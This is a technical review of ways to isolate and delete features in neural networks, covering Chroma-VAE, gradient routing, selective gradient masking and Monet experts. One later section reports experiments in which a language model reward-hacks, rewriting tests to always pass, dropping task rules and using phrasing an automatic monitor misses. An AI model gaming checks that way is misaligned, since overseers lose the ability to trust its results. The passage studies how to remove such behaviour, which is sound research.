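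This is consistent with a measurement by Yang and colleagues, who swapped the colour of every training image and recorded how far each latent dimension moved. The dimensions of z₂ moved less than those of z₁, but a classifier that can rescale its inputs can use even a small movement.

### Raising β

Since a larger β favours independent dimensions, it might be expected to separate colour from digit more cleanly. It made the z₂ classifier worse.

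| β | Colour as in training | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 49.4% |

Accuracy falls together in both columns of the table, down to chance at β = 100, as it would if z₂ were losing the digit. The digit's shape takes more information to encode than the colour does, so a large β penalises it more. This explanation fits the table better than Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a β-VAE cannot disentangle colour and digit because both correlate with the label, and so with each other. If colour had leaked into z₂, accuracy would have stayed high in the first column and collapsed in the second.

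Pal and colleagues also trained a VAE on coloured digits without labels, with β = 2. Varying one of its latent dimensions changed the colour but largely preserved the shape, so the correlation between colour and shape did not prevent this VAE from separating them.

### Faces, clothes and X-rays

Yang and colleagues then used larger datasets. The two CelebA tasks were to predict blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, and attractiveness, with smiling as the shortcut. Each *Dominoes* image joins a picture of a coat or dress, which determines the label, to a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. In all three tasks, the shortcut matched the label in every training image.

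The pneumonia task used about 20,000 X-rays, drawn in roughly equal numbers from two collections. One collection was 90% negative and the other was 90% positive. The shortcut was the background, which contains traces of the machine that took the X-ray.

| Task | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Chroma-VAE: average | Chroma-VAE: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 64.2% | 29.4% | 82.0% | 54.4% |
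| Attractiveness | 62.5% | 21.5% | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Dominoes | 50.4% | 0.6% | 78.5% | 73.8% |
| Pneumonia | 85.0% | 10.3% | 59.9% | 57.8% |

The Dominoes result is impressive because the digit predicted the label in every training image. Just Train Twice therefore had no counterexamples to upweight, and its worst-group accuracy was 0.8%. Yang and colleagues expect Chroma-VAE to work better when the correlation is stronger. Once z₁ contains a perfect shortcut, the core feature can't improve C₁'s predictions, so training C₁ doesn't push that feature into z₁ as well.

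The pneumonia result is much less useful than the rise from 10.3% to 57.8% suggests. With two classes, random guessing gives about 50% accuracy in every group, so the z₂ classifier no longer relies on the background but hasn't learned much about pneumonia. Just Train Twice did about as well, averaging 64.2%, with 52.3% in its worst group. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the VAE, which probably failed to capture some of the features that matter for the diagnosis, since z₂ need not encode anything the decoder can't reconstruct.

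### Choosing the size of z₁

The person training the network chooses in advance the total number of latent dimensions and how many of them go to z₁. Yang and colleagues gave z₁ 8 of 32 dimensions for the coloured digits. They gave it 64 of 128 for the photographs and the X-rays and 4 of 8 for Dominoes, so in the last three cases z₁ was as large as z₂.

The Chroma-VAE paper recommends increasing the total number of latent dimensions until the reconstructions look good, then adjusting z₁'s share by looking at images decoded from each part. If z₁ is too large, it also encodes the core feature, leaving little in z₂ to predict from. This check requires someone who knows what the shortcut is, or can at least recognise it on sight.

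For unknown shortcuts, Yang and colleagues say that most small shares of the latent dimensions work and that average accuracy is usually a good enough guide for choosing one. Relying on average accuracy is risky if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. On the coloured digits, a z₂ that had kept the colour could score about 90%, while the one that worked scored 72.5%, so average accuracy would favour the failed split.

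### Shortcuts that nobody anticipated

Chroma-VAE goes further than most methods towards removing a shortcut that nobody has identified. Images decoded from z₁ might even reveal the shortcut. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes a related approach that uses statistics to rank the dimensions of an ordinary VAE, then has a person review the top three. It identified the patient's position as a shortcut in a set of COVID-19 X-rays and found a previously unreported shortcut in a set of lemon photographs.

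But z₁ collects whatever is cheap and predictive, and this is not always the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues warn that when the shortcut is a whole background, it can contain a lot of information. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A single number in z₁ could record "water", but the decoder also needs details such as the waves and the shoreline to reconstruct the image. If those details are in z₂, the second classifier can use them to infer the background.

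Pal and colleagues tested this with a training set in which the background always matched the bird. Chroma-VAE's worst-group accuracy was 11.2%, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary classifier and 31.0% for their own method, all below chance. But Chroma-VAE's average accuracy was 70.5%, whereas a classifier that only followed the background would have averaged 50% on their test set. Since 78% of the test images were landbirds, Chroma-VAE may have lost the information that distinguishes the birds and classified most images as landbirds.

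On tissue slides from hospitals not in the training data, Chroma-VAE got 74.5% right, compared with 81.6% for an ordinary classifier. It was also 13 points worse than the classifier on hospitals in the training data, which again suggests that z₂ was missing core features. These tests come from a competing method's paper and use 64-by-64-pixel images. The paper's CelebA figures for Chroma-VAE are identical to the original ones, so they don't look like an independent replication.

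Pal and colleagues' own method adds noise to each latent dimension in proportion to its correlation with the label, rather than using a fixed split, and trains the classifier to give the same answer despite the noise. This still assumes that the shortcut predicts the label better than the core features do. A core feature that predicted the label better would get the most noise.

In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to the coloured digits. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but they were harder to learn because a network had to memorise many separate patterns to use them. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied mainly on the digit, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. Nobody has run Chroma-VAE on these images, but with a moderate amount of data C₁ would presumably pull the digit into z₁. The method would then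 discard the core feature (the digit) and keep the shortcut (the watermarks).

Networks with different architectures could send different features to z₁, even with the same training data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which predicted the label. Networks with the common ReLU activation function used only the digit, but a different activation function could shift the preference to the photograph.

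If the marker already predicts the label perfectly, C₁ gains nothing from a second, equally reliable shortcut, so that shortcut can stay in z₂, where the next classifier can find it. Müller and Berens cite an analysis of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source. Left and right markers, annotations and image borders all revealed the source, and a network that lost one of these cues could use another. Repeating the split might remove them one at a time, but without labels for the shortcuts, nobody would know when the next feature removed was the disease.

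A stronger generative model may make the split unnecessary. Yang and colleagues found that VAEs alone did not avoid shortcuts and suggested trying diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models to generate images for a given label. They classify an image by adding noise to it and choosing the label that best helps the model remove the noise. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 32.2% to 79.4%, with no labels for the background. Their training set included some birds on unusual backgrounds, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Pal and colleagues. This kind of classifier still represents the shortcut but gives it less weight, so there is no unit to remove.

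### Splitting with a labelled shortcut

Müller and Berens, whose networks give a labelled shortcut its own dimensions, minimise

½(diagnosis loss + shortcut loss) + λ · D(z_diagnosis, z_shortcut)

where D penalises dependence between the two parts of the latent space. Besides the chest X-rays described earlier, they tested this on scans of the retina. The task was to detect drusen, deposits that can signal eye disease. The shortcut was a filter that imitates noise from the scanner, and it matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images.

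| Training | Drusen, correlation reversed (AUC) | Filter detected from diagnosis dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 90 | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 97 | 53% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 82 | 88% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 93 | 96% |

On scans without the filter, every method had an AUC of 98 or 99, so the split barely reduced performance. Chroma-VAE's pneumonia classifier lost 25 points of average accuracy, though on a different task and by a different measure. One likely reason is that the diagnosis labels influence the diagnosis dimensions here but never influence z₂ in Chroma-VAE.

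*Maximum mean discrepancy* left the filter almost perfectly detectable. Müller and Berens suspect that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. The problem seems simpler, because their formula measures whether the two parts have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If the diagnosis dimensions were an exact copy of the filter's dimensions, the penalty would be essentially zero.

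The extra training for the mutual-information penalty is slow. On the retina scans, training took 76 minutes with this penalty, 10 with distance correlation and rebalancing, and 5 with no countermeasure. How much any of these methods helps depends on how strong the shortcut is. On handwritten digits with line thickness as the shortcut, none helped much until the correlation exceeded 85%.

Labelling one shortcut doesn't protect against another. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) tested this on brain scans and chest X-rays with two shortcuts each, both matching the label in about 90% of the training images. The brain-scan task was to tell younger people from older ones, with sex and the study the scan came from as shortcuts. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with sex and age as shortcuts.

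| Training | Brain: as in training | Brain: reversed | X-ray: as in training | X-ray: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.3% | 27.2% | 82.6% | 42.6% |
| Mutual information, one shortcut | 74.4% | 45.7% | 87.2% | 51.0% |
| Mutual information, both shortcuts | 84.2% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 70.4% |
| Rebalancing for both | 91.8% | 81.9% | 77.7% | 70.3% |

Penalizing only one shortcut left the classifiers at or below chance when both correlations reversed. Penalizing both worked, but only when the losses were carefully balanced. Without that balancing and a learned weighting of the shortcuts, accuracy on the reversed brain scans was 54.0%.

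Rebalancing did almost as well on the reversed data and better on brain scans with no correlation, at 87.3% compared with 82.6%. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing repeats the rare combinations, which more than tripled the number of training examples for the brain scans. They leave the discovery of unknown shortcuts to future work.

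## Gradient routing: choosing during training which units will be removed

Chroma-VAE discards whatever a classifier can most easily use, which may not be the shortcut. With gradient routing, the people training the network choose what to remove. They label examples of it, set aside part of the network for it, and prevent those examples from changing the rest. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by giving each labelled example a mask that specifies which parts of the network its gradient can update.

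### One masked update

An ordinary training step runs an example forward through the network, measures the loss, and then works backwards to find how each weight should change to reduce it. Gradient routing alters only the backward part. If *a* is a layer's vector of activations and *m* is the example's mask, the layer passes on

x = m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ sg(a)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The *stop-gradient* operator, sg, leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The output *x* therefore equals *a* whatever the mask, so every unit still contributes to the prediction. The gradient passes back only through units whose mask entry isn't zero. A fraction weakens the update, and a negative number reverses it.

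Two units might respond to the hospital's marker, with u₁ = w₁s, u₂ = w₂s and output u₁ + u₂. Suppose both weights start at 0, the example has s = 1, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for each weight is then −1, so an ordinary update with a step size of 0.5 raises both weights to 0.5. The output is now correct, but each unit contributes half of it, so pruning one unit leaves the other still responding to the marker.

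With the mask (1, 0), the same update raises w₁ to 0.5 and leaves w₂ at 0. A second update takes w₁ to 0.75, a third to 0.875, and so on towards 1. Pruning u₁ then removes the marker completely.

SoLU, sparsity penalties and disentanglement objectives make monosemantic units more likely, but someone still has to find out what each unit represents. With gradient routing, we know before training starts which units will hold the unwanted features. Because those units will all be deleted together, each can mix several unwanted features, as long as it holds nothing else.

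### Splitting an image encoding

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder, which could not affect the encoding, to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. If the split worked, this decoder should fail on 0–4.

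| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Only 5–9 in training, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only 5–9 in training, activation penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The errors are average differences per pixel. With routing, the second decoder produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The main decoder, which received all 32 numbers, reconstructed every digit well.

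The split depended on the penalties, which discouraged large activations and correlations between the halves. Routing without them left the second half equally good or equally bad for both groups of digits, depending on whether the groups shared a decoder. This may be because blocking an example's gradient can't keep out a feature that the network also learns from other examples. In the fourth row, an encoder never trained on the digits 0 to 4 still encoded them well enough to reconstruct, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

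### Removing stories about trees

For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a three-step procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They added neurons to some layers, routed the unwanted material to the new neurons during training, and then deleted those neurons. A few steps of training on wanted text repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

Gradient routing was tested on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The unwanted material was every story that mentioned a tree, a forest or a woodland, about 20% of the total. Each of the first five layers got 64 extra neurons. The masks applied to individual tokens and acted more strongly on tokens that were more typical of the tree stories. For "tree", the update to the original neurons in those layers was multiplied by −0.75, which pushed them away from predicting the word. The mask for "bird"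 was milder, and "the" updated the whole network as usual.

The obvious alternative is *data filtering*, which means deleting the unwanted stories before training. If the labels are complete, the filtered model is trained on none of the unwanted material, so other methods are unlikely to do better. Cloud and colleagues also compared their method with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which corrupts a trained model's internal response to unwanted text.

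The researchers measured removal as the increase in loss on tree stories. They measured it again after retraining each model on 64 tree stories, because a model that relearns quickly has probably kept most of the knowledge. With complete labels, RMU raised the loss most at first, but retraining undid most of the increase. Filtering was the most robust to retraining. Routing matched RMU after retraining, once they adjusted for the general damage to the routed model.

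The methods' ranking changed when some tree stories had no label and every method treated them as ordinary stories. Routing then removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining.

The more text the researchers routed, the worse the routed model became at the other stories. In a larger run of the experiment, the routed model wrote "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty" in a story about a kind girl named Lily. The filtered model stayed fluent. Given an opening about a big oak tree, it wrote a story in which the tree is named Bob and goes to a shop for thread.

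In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The last column below gives the loss after brief training on general text to repair the model, followed by retraining on two virology texts.

| Test text | Before removal | After removal | After repair and retraining |
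|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 tokens | 2.57 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deleting the neurons raised the loss on general text slightly more than on virology, so the deletion itself was not selective. The repair and retraining brought the loss on general text back to within 0.03 of its original value but left the loss on virology 0.18 higher. The experiment didn't include a model trained on data with virology filtered out, so it doesn't show how close this method comes to never having trained on virology.

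### Absorption

The second row of that table is surprising at first, because words such as "outbreak" were not routed, yet the model became worse at predicting virology text even with the routed tokens left out. The tree experiment is surprising in the same way, because unlabelled tree stories could train the whole network.

Cloud and colleagues attribute both results to what they call *absorption*. Training on labelled examples builds up a feature in the designated region. Because that region takes part in every prediction, the feature also lowers the loss on related unlabelled examples, leaving the rest of the network little to learn from them.

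The two marker units show how this could work. After two routed updates, w₁ is 0.75 and w₂ is 0. The next X-ray has the marker but no label, so it updates both units. The output is only 0.25 too low, so each weight rises by 0.125. This leaves w₂, the weight of the unit that will survive pruning, at 0.125, whereas without routing it would have been 0.5.

The order of the training examples matters in this small case. If the unlabelled X-ray comes first, it raises both weights to 0.5, which makes the output correct. Later labelled X-rays then produce no error, so there is no gradient to route. The effect is less extreme in real training, but labels presumably work best when they are available from the start.

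Absorption also requires the designated region to be active on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues tried an alternative with separate experts for wanted and unwanted stories, with only one active at a time. The expert for wanted stories could not use what the other had learned, so it learned about trees from the unlabelled stories itself, and removal failed unless every tree story had a label.

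### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the masks to reduce the damage to everything else. The original masks block the gradient at a layer's activations, which also disturbs the updates to earlier layers. They also let unwanted examples change the weights that lead out of the masked units. *Selective gradient masking* computes all the gradients normally and then sets those for the protected weights to zero. The network has two sets of parameters, one to keep and one to remove, and three kinds of training example:

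| Label | Parameters to keep | Parameters to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Active, not updated | Active, updated |
| Wanted | Active, updated | Set to zero |
| None | Active, updated | Active, updated |

The second row teaches the network to manage without the part that somebody will later delete.

The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material. Each block of the 64-million-parameter model reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 neurons for Spanish. Shilov and colleagues withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories. With 20% unlabelled, the network trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any mask. A model trained on filtered data would also have learned from all of these tokens. After the reserved units were removed, the network predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000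 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

This percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take that as a good sign for larger models, though all the models in this comparison are tiny.

They also looked for absorption directly by running unlabelled stories through a trained model and measuring how strongly each story would update the two sets of parameters, relative to their size. Spanish stories mostly updated the Spanish part, as expected if absorption occurs. But the parameters to be kept got almost as strong an update from Spanish as from English, which is hard to explain given how little Spanish they learned. The researchers suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

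The masked model was slightly worse at English than a filtered model. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

The second test was closer to practice. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using article labels from Wikipedia's automatic classifier. An article about medicine can contain plenty of biology without being labeled as biology, so they compared the method with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

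The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and lowered general-knowledge performance by about 5%, or 6% according to another passage of the paper. The filtered models did better on general knowledge than an ordinary model because they were trained on additional general articles in the time saved by filtering.

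The middle column shows the collateral damage: masking removed much more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the weak filter did. Some of this was probably biology in articles on these subjects, which should be removed. The rest may be ordinary medical knowledge that the network stored in the biology neurons. The two can't be told apart from the loss figures.

To test how easily the models could regain biology knowledge, Shilov and colleagues retrained them on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. The RMU model matched an ordinary model's biology loss after 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model after 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models after 92 million each. The masked model was slightly worse in general, which could explain part of its slow recovery, so they repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped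 early to match it. The masked model's biology loss then fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, so some of its biology knowledge was evidently still easy to recover, but the two took about equally long to recover fully.

Even before removal, the masked model had a penalty of 85% on biology, because so few of its parameters could learn from biology articles. This matters only if someone also wants to keep the full model. The penalty before removal fell to 30% when biology articles could also update the embeddings and some output weights and had more neurons reserved for them. It still rose to 88% after removal.

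### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended routing to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They wanted a single model whose owner could switch off virology for most users but leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. Each block of the network has a large core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A text on one of these subjects activates the core and that subject's module, and always updates the module.

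It also updates the core half the time. Even so, the 800-million-parameter model with its modules switched off did about as badly on the removed subjects as models that were never trained on them, and kept nearly all of its general ability. Training separate filtered models for the five combinations that Roland and colleagues tested took five times as much computation.

Roland and colleagues score a model on each subject by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a removed subject should score low. When only half of the training data had labels, the removed subjects averaged 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. With complete labels, small add-on modules trained on top of a filtered model did as well as routing, so routing's advantage appears when labels are missing. They attribute this advantage to absorption but did not test that explanation directly.

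In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results of routing stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed relatively more as the models grew. Retraining on about half a million tokens also recovered less in larger models, partly because that amount of text is a smaller fraction of their training data. But the subjects were easy to tell apart, and Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one if the two overlap heavily.

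### Examples without a label and features without a label

In the experiments with missing labels, the unlabelled examples were usually a random sample of a kind of data that the network had also seen with labels. For example, the Spanish neurons can predict unlabelled Spanish stories as well as labelled ones. This is useful for a hospital that has found the marker on some of its X-rays and suspects that it has missed others.

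Deleting the designated region would presumably leave most of a shortcut that nobody has noticed. No labelled examples build up the shortcut in that region, so nothing there absorbs it. In selective gradient masking, an example labelled "wanted" trains only the parameters to keep, so those parameters also learn any unnoticed shortcut in it. An unlabelled example updates both sets of parameters, but the set to remove is a small fraction of the network.

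In an intermediate case, the unlabelled feature resembles a labelled one. The virology result is an example, since routing 20 tokens affected the prediction of others. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this case more deliberately in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model that learns by trial and error gets its reward in a way its developers did not intend. An automatic monitor caught some kinds of hack and always missed others.

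Researchers added two sets of neurons, called adapters, to an already trained language model. Attempts that a monitor flagged updated only the adapter that the researchers would later delete. All other attempts updated both adapters.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing a short program and its test. The monitor flagged attempts that replaced the test with one that always passes, but not attempts that deleted the rule against using a number twice. Penalising the flagged attempts taught the model the second trick, which it used about 26% of the time. With routing, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the adapter was deleted, it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before training. Without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the adapter was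 deleted.

This looks like the removal of an unlabelled feature, but the model never learned the second trick during training. It was already getting its reward with the first trick, so training did not push it towards another, and there was no second feature to absorb.

Six smaller tasks come closer to a real test. In one, a model answered simple questions and got extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", but the monitor never flagged "indeed". In some of these tasks, the model used undetected hacks throughout training, and deleting the adapter still suppressed them better than penalties or filtering did. This may be partly due to an additional step, in which Ward and colleagues trained the adapter they kept by itself and penalised flagged answers.

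Ward and colleagues consider their own evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments, the updates did not separate between the two adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found. They note that removal fails if what the deleted adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. "Indeed" is similar to "actually", and a hospital that routed printed markers might similarly catch a handwritten one, but it has no reason to expect the same routing to catch a difference in brightness between two scanners.

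*Learn to be Unlearned* uses no labels; it automatically groups the training texts by meaning and routes each group to its own block of parameters. This could confine a subject that nobody had named. It would confine a shortcut only if the shortcut coincided with one of the groups, and a small marker in the corner of an X-ray probably wouldn't, because it hardly changes what the image is about.

### When the shortcut and the core feature share an example

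No published experiment appears to have applied gradient routing to a spurious feature in a classifier. Cloud and colleagues applied it to a classifier of everyday photographs, but they routed by class, assigning 50 categories to each half of a layer. The halves specialised as intended, but accuracy fell considerably.

Language and subject matter suit routing because they divide the training data, as when each story is in either Spanish or English. A marker and a cloudy lung, however, can appear in the same X-ray. A classifier has only one loss per image, so the same mask applies to what it learns about the marker and the disease. A language model has a separate loss for every token, so "tree" can have a different mask from "the" in the same story.

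This calculation, which isn't from any of the papers, shows what can go wrong. As before, *c* is the disease and *s* the marker, each +1 or −1, and they agree in 90% of the X-rays. Two units, u₁ and u₂, each learn their own mixture of *c* and *s*, starting from zero, and the output is their sum. Every X-ray with the marker is labeled and routed to u₁, while the others update both units.

A pneumonia patient with the marker and a healthy patient without it push the weights in the same direction, because *c*, *s* and the correct answer all change sign together. The same holds for the two kinds of patient whose marker and disease disagree. The marked and unmarked halves of the data therefore teach exactly the same mixture. The first unit learns from both halves and the second from one, so if the network arrives at the output 2*c* + *s*,

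u₁ = ⅔(2c + s), u₂ = ⅓(2c + s)

Pruning u₁ shrinks the output to a third of its size, but the marker still counts half as much as the disease, so every patient gets the same diagnosis as before.

This assumes that a missing marker works as evidence of health. If the units respond only to a visible marker, u₂ never learns to use it, just as if the marked X-rays had been filtered out. But u₂ then has to learn about the disease from X-rays of which only 10% show pneumonia. Meanwhile u₁ learns about the disease from every X-ray, which leaves less for u₂ to learn, so absorption draws the core feature into the unit that will be deleted.

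Something similar may have happened in Ward and colleagues' experiments. "A banana is actually yellow" is both a correct answer and a hack, so when it is flagged, the adapter that will be removed learns both the correct answer and the hack. They note that useful abilities may be lost this way, and that their method often did worse on the intended task than penalties did. When they left out the additional training of the adapter they kept, performance on the intended task dropped almost to zero in two of the six small tasks, and in another it fell below that of the untrained model.

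The same remedy would work for the X-rays. If u₂ trains with u₁ switched off on a set of X-rays in which the marker and the disease are independent, it learns to detect the disease and ignores the marker. But anyone with such a set could train an ordinary classifier on it, so routing would add little unless the set were very small.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same digit in two colours. It compares how much each feature contributes to the classifier's decision in the two images and corrects the training where the contributions differ. Each pair isolates the colour, which a mask for a whole image can't do. However, whoever makes the pairs has to know about the colour, and the method teaches the classifier to ignore it without concentrating it in particular units, so there is no unit to prune afterwards.

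## Language models built from many small experts or named concepts

Gradient routing requires labels before training, and it works best when the unwanted material fills whole examples. Another approach is to build a language model from many small parts and choose which ones to remove after training. One design has very many small experts, and training alone determines what each one does. Another has a long list of named concepts and a separate part for everything the names don't cover.

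### Mixture-of-experts layers

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same hidden layer in each block. A *mixture-of-experts* layer replaces it with several smaller networks, the experts, and a *router* that computes a score for each expert from the token's activation vector *x*. Only the few experts with the highest scores contribute, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σ gᵢ · Vᵢσ(Uᵢx)

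Here gᵢ is the score of expert *i*, Uᵢ and Vᵢ are its input and output weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. Fixing gᵢ at zero prunes the expert.

Removal works fairly well when labels determine which expert processes each text. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), each labelled type of text, such as legal or medical writing, has its own expert. Switching off an expert raised the model's average perplexity on that expert's type of text from 18.2 to 28.5. A model trained without that type of text had a perplexity of 30.6, so switching off the expert removed most of what the model had gained from training on it.

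Without labels, an expert can end up with any mixture of subjects. Most such models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer, too few for each to specialise narrowly. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested the effect of adding experts to an image network. It zeroed one expert at a time and measured how much accuracy each class lost. The more experts the layer had, the more the lost accuracy was concentrated in a single class.

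### How Monet fits 262,144 experts into a layer

Storing a very large number of separate experts takes too much memory. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) calculate that a million separate experts, each with only one neuron, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Their own model, Monet, instead builds experts from interchangeable halves. A layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and every pairing counts as an expert, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144. The expert made from first half *i* and second half *j* is

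Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + b′ⱼ

where bᵢ and b′ⱼ are constants. One router scores the first halves and another scores the second halves, and an expert's score is the product of the two. A second version of Monet splits each expert into left and right halves, and it did better on most benchmarks.

According to a LessWrong post about Monet, all the halves together contain as many neurons as an ordinary hidden layer. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 512 first halves with 16 neurons each, for a total of 8,192, the usual number for a model of that size. A Monet layer is therefore close to an ordinary layer, except that few groups of neurons are active at a time and each group's activations can go to different output weights.

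Sharing the halves makes the experts less independent. If a pair of routers selects first halves 1 and 2 and second halves 3 and 4 for a token, it activates all four pairings, even if only two are useful. Monet reduces this problem by running several pairs of routers side by side, so that one pair can select expert (1, 3) and another (2, 4).

Sharing halves between experts also complicates pruning. Deleting the weights of expert (1, 3) would affect other experts, because each of its halves also belongs to 511 others. Park and colleagues instead set the score of that one pairing to zero. This requires computing every pairing separately, which takes more memory and computation than running Monet normally. The weights stay in the model, and expert (1, 4) still detects the same input pattern that expert (1, 3) did, although it affects the output differently. Park and colleagues did not test how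 quickly a pruned model relearns, as the gradient routing experiments did.

Two extra losses influence how Monet uses its experts. One spreads tokens evenly over the expert halves, and the other trains the routers to give most of the score to a single half. Neither loss uses labels or compares what different experts represent.

To measure the loss in accuracy from using experts, Park and colleagues trained dense models, which have no experts, on the same 100 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with zero and five worked examples in the prompt.

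| Dense / Monet parameters | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Monet is consistently a little worse than the dense model, despite being slightly larger. The 1.4-billion-parameter version also needs about 8% more computation than its dense counterpart. Mixture-of-experts models usually save computation by running only a few experts, but Monet computes all the halves and then discards most of the results.

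### Removing a school subject

Park and colleagues tested removal on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which they sorted into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing score for that subject was at least twice its score for any other. The average subject had about 2.2% of the experts, with a range from 0.7% for "other" to 7.5% for history. Roughly two thirds of all experts were not assigned to any subject.

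They then switched off one subject's experts at a time and ran a similar test on three other models. In the dense model, they suppressed neurons that responded mainly to one subject. In OLMoE, a standard mixture-of-experts model, no expert met the factor-of-two rule, so they removed the experts that each subject activated most often. In Gemma 2, they inserted SAEs and suppressed some of their directions. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the 14 subjects, in percentage points.

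| Model | Targeted subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Dense model | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 with SAEs, compared with Gemma 2 alone | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 2 with SAEs, compared with no directions suppressed | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Suppressing experts in Monet caused the least unintended damage relative to the intended effect. The dense model is the fairest comparison because it was trained on the same data and is nearly the same size, but the researchers suppressed about 6% of its neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts.

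The fourth row greatly overstates the harm from suppressing SAE directions because it includes the loss from inserting the SAEs. Insertion alone lowered Gemma's accuracy by 3.9 points, since SAEs reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly. The last row leaves out this loss and shows that suppressing the chosen directions hardly affected any subject, including the targeted one. The LessWrong post gave reconstruction errors as a suspected cause of Gemma's poor result, and a commenter reported a similar drop from using reconstructed activations.

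Monet's drop of 2.7 points is also small in absolute terms. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The unpruned model averaged only 35%, so removal took away about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. In biology, accuracy fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, so the model kept most of that advantage. In mathematics, the model was already at chance level before pruning. Engineering has only 145 questions, so its drop of 4.1 points amounts to six questions.

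### Removing a programming language

The effect was much larger in a version of Monet trained on code. Park and colleagues used the same method to select experts for six programming languages and measured how many programming problems the model could solve in at least one of 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Experts switched off | Solved before | Solved after | Average change in the other five languages |
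|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 |
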